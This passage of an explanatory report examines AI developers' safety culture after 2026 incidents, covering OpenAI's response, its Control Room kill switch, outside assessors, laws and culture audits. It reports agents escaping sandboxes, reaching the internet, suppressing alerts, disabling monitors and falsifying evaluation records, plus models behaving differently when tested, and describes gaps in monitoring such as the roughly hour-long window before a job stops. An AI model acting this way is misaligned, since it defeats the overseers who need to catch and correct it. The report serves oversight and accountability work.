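OpenAI's *Safety Systems*, a list of the company's safety posts, includes one on findings and commitments after "unauthorized model activity" affected Australian government websites. The post is listed between two from September, so OpenAI probably published it that month. California's complaint also alleges attacks on foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, which may be the same events. Readers can't work out how long the Australian government waited to hear without knowing when the activity happened or when OpenAI learned of it.

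After press reports about its agents' behaviour on the public internet, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. SiliconANGLE reported that the company was still notifying people its models had affected in less significant ways. OpenAI then published a framework for reporting misalignment, with six initial reports.

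Six reports are far fewer than the 80 alleged incidents. METR had documented 44 cases across the major developers in which agents defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. The three numbers probably rest on different definitions, so the differences between them don't measure how many incidents are hidden, but they do suggest that the table leaves out many.

### What changed after July

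OpenAI responded to the break-in with repairs and with wider changes to the way it trains and tests models.

| Weakness in July | Repair | Change in conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Agents found ways onto the internet | Close the flaws they used | Train frontier models without live internet access |
| No monitor watched the research model | Turn on a monitor | Require monitoring for reinforcement learning on all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
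| Staff let the test continue after an alarm | Stop that test | Pause the work unless staff can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false |
| Staff took days to find and stop every copy of the model | Shut down each job | Build one system that can stop any research job |

The rule about pausing may be the most important of these changes because it reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, staff continued the test because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alarm was false before continuing. Before both shuttle accidents, NASA's engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe.

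By 25 July OpenAI had also stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. In August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, said that people would have to wait "as long as it takes" for their training runs to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The new monitoring needs about 20 per cent more computing power, which leaves about 17 per cent less for training if the number of chips is fixed.

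On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each job needs permission from Control Room before a model can produce any output. If a person or a monitor withdraws permission, the model stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, every model that depends on it stops. Jobs that use agents also need an approved safety case. In July, by contrast, OpenAI was still finding and shutting down a stray version of the research model nine days after linking the agents to Hugging Face.

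CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when someone or something decides to stop the job. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and staff then have up to 30 more minutes to rule out a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour if the monitor does not stop it automatically. OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. An hour would then have been fast enough, although the staff who received the alarm in June also had time to act.

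Agents can also tamper with the monitoring meant to catch them. METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). In July, agents falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the records that METR evaluated, though OpenAI found that the tampering it observed had not reached the logs its monitors use. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

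In its November description of how it manages frontier risk, OpenAI accepts that a sandbox alone cannot contain very capable models. It relies on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave. According to IT之家, it loosens the restrictions when employees start using a model, which can then reach more of the internet and of the company's messages and code. The ban on live internet access therefore does not cover the stage when agents disabled their monitoring.

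Zarkesh reported that Anthropic transferred researchers to safety work, which should give it more people to investigate incidents. Its six-week training delay is poor evidence that it was learning from its own break-ins because, according to InfoCom, Anthropic said it decided on the delay independently of any safety incidents.

### Signs of learning, or repairs under pressure

OpenAI's response could mean the company is learning to act on warnings, or that it is making technical repairs because outsiders are watching. The incident of 20 September helps to test both explanations because it happened after OpenAI announced its first round of changes.

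An OpenAI model in training used a mistake in the network settings to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI says its own monitor caught this, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The company stopped training and evaluating all its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, so the pause must have begun around the time of the incident. It had disclosed the incident by 25 September, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

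OpenAI's response was much better than the one in May and June, when staff saw agents reach the internet without permission and work continued. OpenAI could have just corrected the network settings and carried on, but it stopped far more than the one faulty run. It later said that the pause had hurt it competitively, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards.

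But the model should not have got out. OpenAI announced stricter network isolation on 18 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Eight days later, OpenAI warned in a technical report that agents could find and exploit a single wrong setting in an otherwise secure system. Less than a month after that, one of its models exploited such a setting. OpenAI understood the danger before it dealt with it, and it restarted frontier training without live internet access only after this second escape. In its defence, no company can eliminate every wrong setting, and the monitor worked when the network controls failed.

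The timing is also consistent with OpenAI having acted under pressure. Hugging Face had already made the July break-in public, and journalists had reported on other incidents, before OpenAI promised a disclosure standard. Bonta announced a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Developers are also legally required to report some serious incidents. OpenAI says its new measures were part of a general tightening as its models became more capable, and not solely a response to the break-in. Because OpenAI was under scrutiny throughout, its conduct in September cannot show how it would have behaved without that scrutiny.

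The American nuclear industry's reforms after Three Mile Island showed that organisations can learn under outside pressure. Since July, OpenAI has gone beyond technical repair by changing who has to prove what after an alarm and accepting a lasting demand on its computing power. It has made less progress on finding organisational causes. It has published thousands of words on how the agents escaped but has not explained why its staff let them continue in June.

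There is also little public evidence on whether the new rules work. OpenAI has not released independent tests of Control Room, or figures on how often it has stopped a job. The company could publish how many serious alarms its monitors raise each month, how many led to a pause, and how often managers overruled staff who wanted one. Data on alarms shortly before a planned release would be especially informative, because that is when the company has the most to lose from a pause.

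## Ways to build a safety culture and check that it exists

OpenAI now tells staff to pause work after a serious alarm unless they can quickly show that it is false. The rule will work only if the engineer on call believes that managers want her to follow it even the night before a deadline. Executives can't create that belief with an announcement, but how they treat the engineer afterwards will show her colleagues whether managers want the rule followed.

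### What leaders can change

In *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (1985), Edgar Schein argued that employees work out an organisation's real priorities by watching its leaders. They notice what leaders measure and ask about, what they spend money on, whom they reward, promote and dismiss, how they themselves behave, and what they do in a crisis. Schein thought mission statements, organisation charts and written procedures had much less influence, and helped only when they matched what leaders did.

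Paul O'Neill, who ran the American aluminium company Alcoa from 1987 to 1999, used most of these methods. He told investors at the start that workers' safety would be his priority, and he expected managers to report injuries to him within a day, with a plan to prevent a repeat. In 1996 he fired a senior executive who had failed to pass on reports that fumes had made workers ill at a Mexican plant. During his tenure, the rate of working days lost to injury fell from 1.86 to about 0.2 per 100 workers. But this is one company with no comparison group, and injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of a disaster. Better evidence comes from Zohar's small experiment, in which minor injuries fell after maintenance supervisors began to talk more about safety.

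### Four measures for an AI developer

An AI developer could start by giving more people the authority to stop a training run. OpenAI's September guidelines would give several senior people a veto. A developer could extend this power to the engineer on call, as junior sailors have similar authority on aircraft carriers, and promise not to penalise her for an honest false alarm. If she wrongly pauses a 60-day run ten times for half an hour each, the company loses five hours, or about a third of one per cent of the run.

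The evidence for giving staff the power to stop work comes mainly from descriptions of safe organisations. The Michigan hospital project gave nurses the power to stop a doctor, but it made so many other changes that nobody can tell how much this one contributed. The power also helps only if staff use it.

Developers could also count safety results towards promotion, but they have to choose the results carefully. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people. Its owner, Transocean, still told shareholders it had recorded its best year for safety and based part of its executives' bonuses on this, because its bonus formula used company-wide incident rates. A developer that rewards teams for having few incidents will also teach them to report few. It would be better to reward work that other people can check, such as faults an engineer found in her own system, or repairs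 her team finished on time. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a training run's safety would count in its managers' performance reviews, but no developer has published evidence on whether such a policy changes what managers do.

Companies disagree about where in the organization safety staff should work. OpenAI split up its central team for assessing catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives the argument for moving specialists in biological and cyber risks into the teams that build the systems. The argument is that a central team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, and that its members know less about the models than the engineers do.

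A developer could place safety staff in research teams but have a separate safety department, which reports directly to the board, decide their pay and promotions. At Boeing, the engineers who checked designs for the regulator depended on the company for both. The failures at Boeing and NASA suggest that the separate department would be the better arrangement, but no study has compared the two at AI developers.

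Drills and red-teaming can provide some of the routine that Manheim thought AI work lacked. In a drill, the company could send a realistic false alarm to the on-call engineer without warning, then record how long she takes to pause the run and whom she phones first. If she phones a research manager to ask permission, she probably doesn't feel free to pause the run on her own, which the company could not learn from its written policy.

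Of the four measures, red-teaming has the best direct evidence, at least for finding faults. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had also found new weaknesses in a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. According to Hindustan Times, METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings. It is less clear whether such exercises make ordinary engineers more careful. Airline pilots' attitudes slipped back without refresher courses, so a developer should expect to repeat its drills for as long as it trains models.

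### How the nuclear industry assesses a culture

The IAEA's guide *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) advises nuclear organisations to combine several methods, because each has a weakness that another can make up for.

| Method | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Differences in opinion between teams and ranks | Staff may give the answer they think managers want |
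| Interviews and group discussions | Why people act as they do | Staff may fear that managers will identify them |
| Observation | What people do at meetings and during work | People may take more care while someone is watching |
| Documents | What happened over months or years | Records may be incomplete or false |

The assessors first describe what they find without judging it, then compare it with the traits of a strong safety culture. If they judged too early, they might look only for evidence of the traits on their list and miss an assumption that nobody had thought to include.

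The methods are most useful when their results conflict. Suppose 90 per cent of a developer's engineers agree in a survey that they could stop an unsafe training run. The company's records list 40 serious alarms in a year, and engineers paused training after three of them. In interviews, several engineers say that they have the authority but that "you'd want to be very sure". An assessor then sits in on a review of the latest alarm, where the manager spends forty minutes on the lost computing time and five on the cause. An assessor who saw only the survey would have rated the company well. The small number of pauses in the records might have a harmless explanation, such as a faulty alarm. Together, the four methods suggest that people at the company assume engineers should stop a run only when they are sure there is a problem.

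Boeing's expert panel combined documents, surveys and interviews in a similar way. But the method takes a lot of time and depends on the assessors' judgement. No study has shown that the full combination predicts accidents better than a survey alone.

Outside reviewers have already used some of these methods at an AI developer. For METR's October 2025 review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic provided internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. METR used these sources to judge how dangerous the models were, but they could also help an assessor judge how staff respond to danger if the questions were different.

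### What developers promise about their culture

The broadest public comparison of AI developers' commitments on safety culture is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which relies on documents alone. It scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0 per cent for no mention, through 10 per cent for a bare mention, up to 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment. The median overall score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, OpenAI scored 33 per cent, and Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent.

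Three of the criteria concern culture:

- **Leadership.** Does the framework commit the company's leaders to managing risk? Anthropic, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 each scored 50 per cent. Google DeepMind and Meta scored 10.
- **Risk culture.** Does it make attention to risk part of daily work? Eight of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or lower. The chip maker NVIDIA scored highest, with 75 per cent, for promising regular safety drills and interviews in which engineers can describe early signs of risk.
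- **Speaking up.** Can staff report problems without fear? Anthropic and G42 scored 90 per cent, and Microsoft and xAI scored 75. The other companies did much worse. OpenAI received 25 per cent because its framework referred to a whistleblower policy but did not promise to protect staff from retaliation.

Anthropic's high score for speaking up reflects specific promises. Staff can anonymously report breaches of the company's policy to the executive responsible for it, and reports about that executive go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

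The leadership scores are less informative. xAI earned its 50 per cent partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security", which takes little effort to write. It had also promised to share test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual published summary of tests. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they graded documents and not behaviour, so a company with good habits and a short framework can score lower than one that writes well and does little. OpenAI had the second-highest overall score, but its staff let a test continue after the alarm in June 2026.

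The study's other limits matter less. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third overall. The researchers also scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. But readers can check the scores, because the researchers published the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780. A lack of scientific knowledge is unlikely to explain the low scores for risk culture, because companies that lack drills and anonymous reporting could adopt them immediately. A company that copied the best provision among the 12 companies for each governance criterion, including those on culture, would score 75 per cent for governance, compared with a median of 20 per cent.

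### What laws and codes require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is unusual in addressing culture directly. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to "promote a healthy risk culture", and the code gives examples of signs that they have done so:

- leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff
- staff can challenge decisions about serious risks
- people who assess risks have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking
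- anonymous surveys find that staff know how to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so
- staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report
- the company tells staff each year about its whistleblower policy
- it does not retaliate against workers who take evidence of serious risks to the authorities.

Several of these signs concern what people do, which makes them better evidence than a statement in a framework. A regulator could ask how many reports staff made last year and what the company changed as a result. But the signs are only examples, the code sets no minimum standard for any of them, and a company can run the survey itself. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover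 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

American state laws concentrate on publishing and reporting. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer that breaks the law, including by departing from its own framework, can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report. In 2026, Illinois legislators took up a transparency bill that OpenAI supported.

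California's definition of a critical safety incident leaves out most near misses. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Agents leaving notes for one another on an internal server, as OpenAI's did in May, would probably not qualify. The aviation industry learned to collect reports of near misses, but California's law does not yet require AI developers to do so.

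Senate Bill 53 also lets developers decide whether to have an outside audit. A large developer must disclose how much it used outside evaluators, but it can report that it used none. The separate California bill that OpenAI backed, on independent audits, is meant to address this gap.

In place of a national law, the United States has an accord that no court can enforce. In late September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". Its four safety measures include independent evaluation, and the Associated Press reported that the companies also promised internal controls and a board committee. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the accord did not specify how the reviews should work, so each company has negotiated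 its own terms with its reviewers.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have used outside testers for years. Since it launched GPT-4, OpenAI has invited them to measure dangerous capabilities, review its methods and probe models in their own fields of expertise. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that these testers often had to work with restricted models, little information and little time. The EU's code calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside assessors work inside the company with more access, similar to an employee's.

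Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to that description. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

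OpenAI announced safety agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may see material including source code, training data and unreleased models, depending on the assessment. The blogger Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describe the limits. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the magazine's account of the terms largely agrees with Zvi's.

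| Assessor | What it examines | Limits on access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its own findings; Anthropic can redact narrow categories, and METR can object publicly |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Narrow scope | Only what Anthropic approves |
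| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, on agreed terms | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential material |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Staff whom OpenAI authorises; agreed models and periods | Two reports, after redaction |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; selected models and staff | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
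| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", which OpenAI has not defined | Some findings; its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Most of these assessments concern models. Zvi points out that none of the four at OpenAI checks whether the company follows its own safety practices. But METR's remit at Anthropic covers practices and incidents, and its staff work in the same building as the people they would need to observe. They could do much of a culture assessment, although METR's published reviews so far have covered models, monitoring systems and risk reports.

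The rules on talking to employees matter most for understanding a culture. Apollo can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo must inform OpenAI before discussing anything substantial, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, noted that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, which could show an outsider what employees tell one another.

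Apollo cannot publish what it learns from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team routinely ignores alarms. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and the records are unclear, readers will learn only that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The rule protects the company from gossip, and Apollo can explain how a refusal limits its conclusions. But the engineer takes a risk by speaking, and the public may never hear what she said.

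OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold data just because the data makes the company look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The intellectual property exception is a problem because a company's most valuable secrets can also be the best evidence of risk. For example, a model's design affects whether people can read its reasoning, yet Anthropic does not share its models' architecture even with METR.

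By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of limiting the whole assessment to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that this was only the initial access and that Meinke had misrepresented it. He said assessors had the company's largest reinforcement learning run, its transcripts and monitors, and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither man named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Nightingale expects Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Meinke's public complaint in the middle of the project is at least a sign that Apollo does not feel obliged to keep quiet.

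OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for assessments of this kind and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. This is reasonable for a first attempt that no law required, but it is much less than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, though developers give it free access to their models. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could survive losing any one company's goodwill. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic wants its evaluators to be independent, which would rule out owning Anthropic shares or taking funding from the company. OpenAI's arrangements look more commercial. Infobae describes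 Apollo as an outside organisation that OpenAI hired, and Zvi thinks Goodfire's work resembles a contractor's. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

Anthropic and OpenAI can influence assessors through access as well as money, because each company chooses who examines it and may not readmit an assessor that offends it. Reuters reported that both had sought strict control over publication as recently as 5 October, though Anthropic's position softened within days. Anthropic said that Reuters' account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. More than 200 researchers signed a letter asking that assessors control their own findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. None of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored included a commitment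 to let outside evaluators report without interference.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much it can matter who pays an auditor. Factories there hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when they were actually above it. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly selected some factories for a different system. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution. Emissions are easier to measure than the safety of a model or the culture of a developer, and Gujarat had hundreds of factories to which auditors could be assigned. But AI developers could pay into a similar fund, and a public body could choose the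 assessors.

### Whether companies perform for the assessor

A company that knows what an assessor will examine can behave well in those areas and carry on as before elsewhere. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars that regulators had approved for years. Their software detected laboratory emissions tests, partly because the steering wheel did not turn, and switched the pollution controls fully on during the tests but cut them back on the road.

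Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times. A BMW they also tested mostly stayed within the limit. They published the results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

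An AI developer could similarly mislead assessors by coaching staff before interviews, tidying its records or offering its best-behaved model. It could also produce misleading results unintentionally. Apollo and OpenAI have found that models may behave differently when they detect a test, so a model can pass for much the same reason the diesel cars did.

This is a good objection to scheduled tests, but the Volkswagen case also suggests an answer, which is to measure ordinary use. For an AI developer, this means examining records of training runs and of employees' everyday work with models. Apollo is due to look for attempts at subversion during internal use, and METR will study transcripts from OpenAI's largest run.

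Assessors should choose these records themselves. If a team skips a required safety check on 10 per cent of its jobs, an assessor who picks 20 jobs at random has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one skipped check (1 − 0.9^20). If the team picks the jobs, the chance could be zero. If the team skips the check on only 2 per cent of jobs, a random sample of 20 has a 33 per cent chance of including a skipped check, and the assessor would need about 150 jobs to raise that to 95 per cent. Assessors can use AI agents to read more records than people could, but METR and Redwood found in the Hugging Face investigation that such agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

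Keeping assessors on site for months also makes it harder for a company to keep up a performance. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners regulators place inside large banks. But people who work beside a company every day can get used to its habits. Government inspectors based at Davis-Besse saw signs of the corrosion but did not understand them. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, bank examiners had 31 unresolved findings against Silicon Valley Bank when it collapsed in 2023, but they had not forced it to fix the problems in time.

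Those examiners at least had legal powers they could have used. Volkswagen confessed because regulators could keep its cars off the market. Under the agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI, an assessor that finds a serious problem can tell the company, publish what it is allowed to, or leave, but it cannot delay a release.
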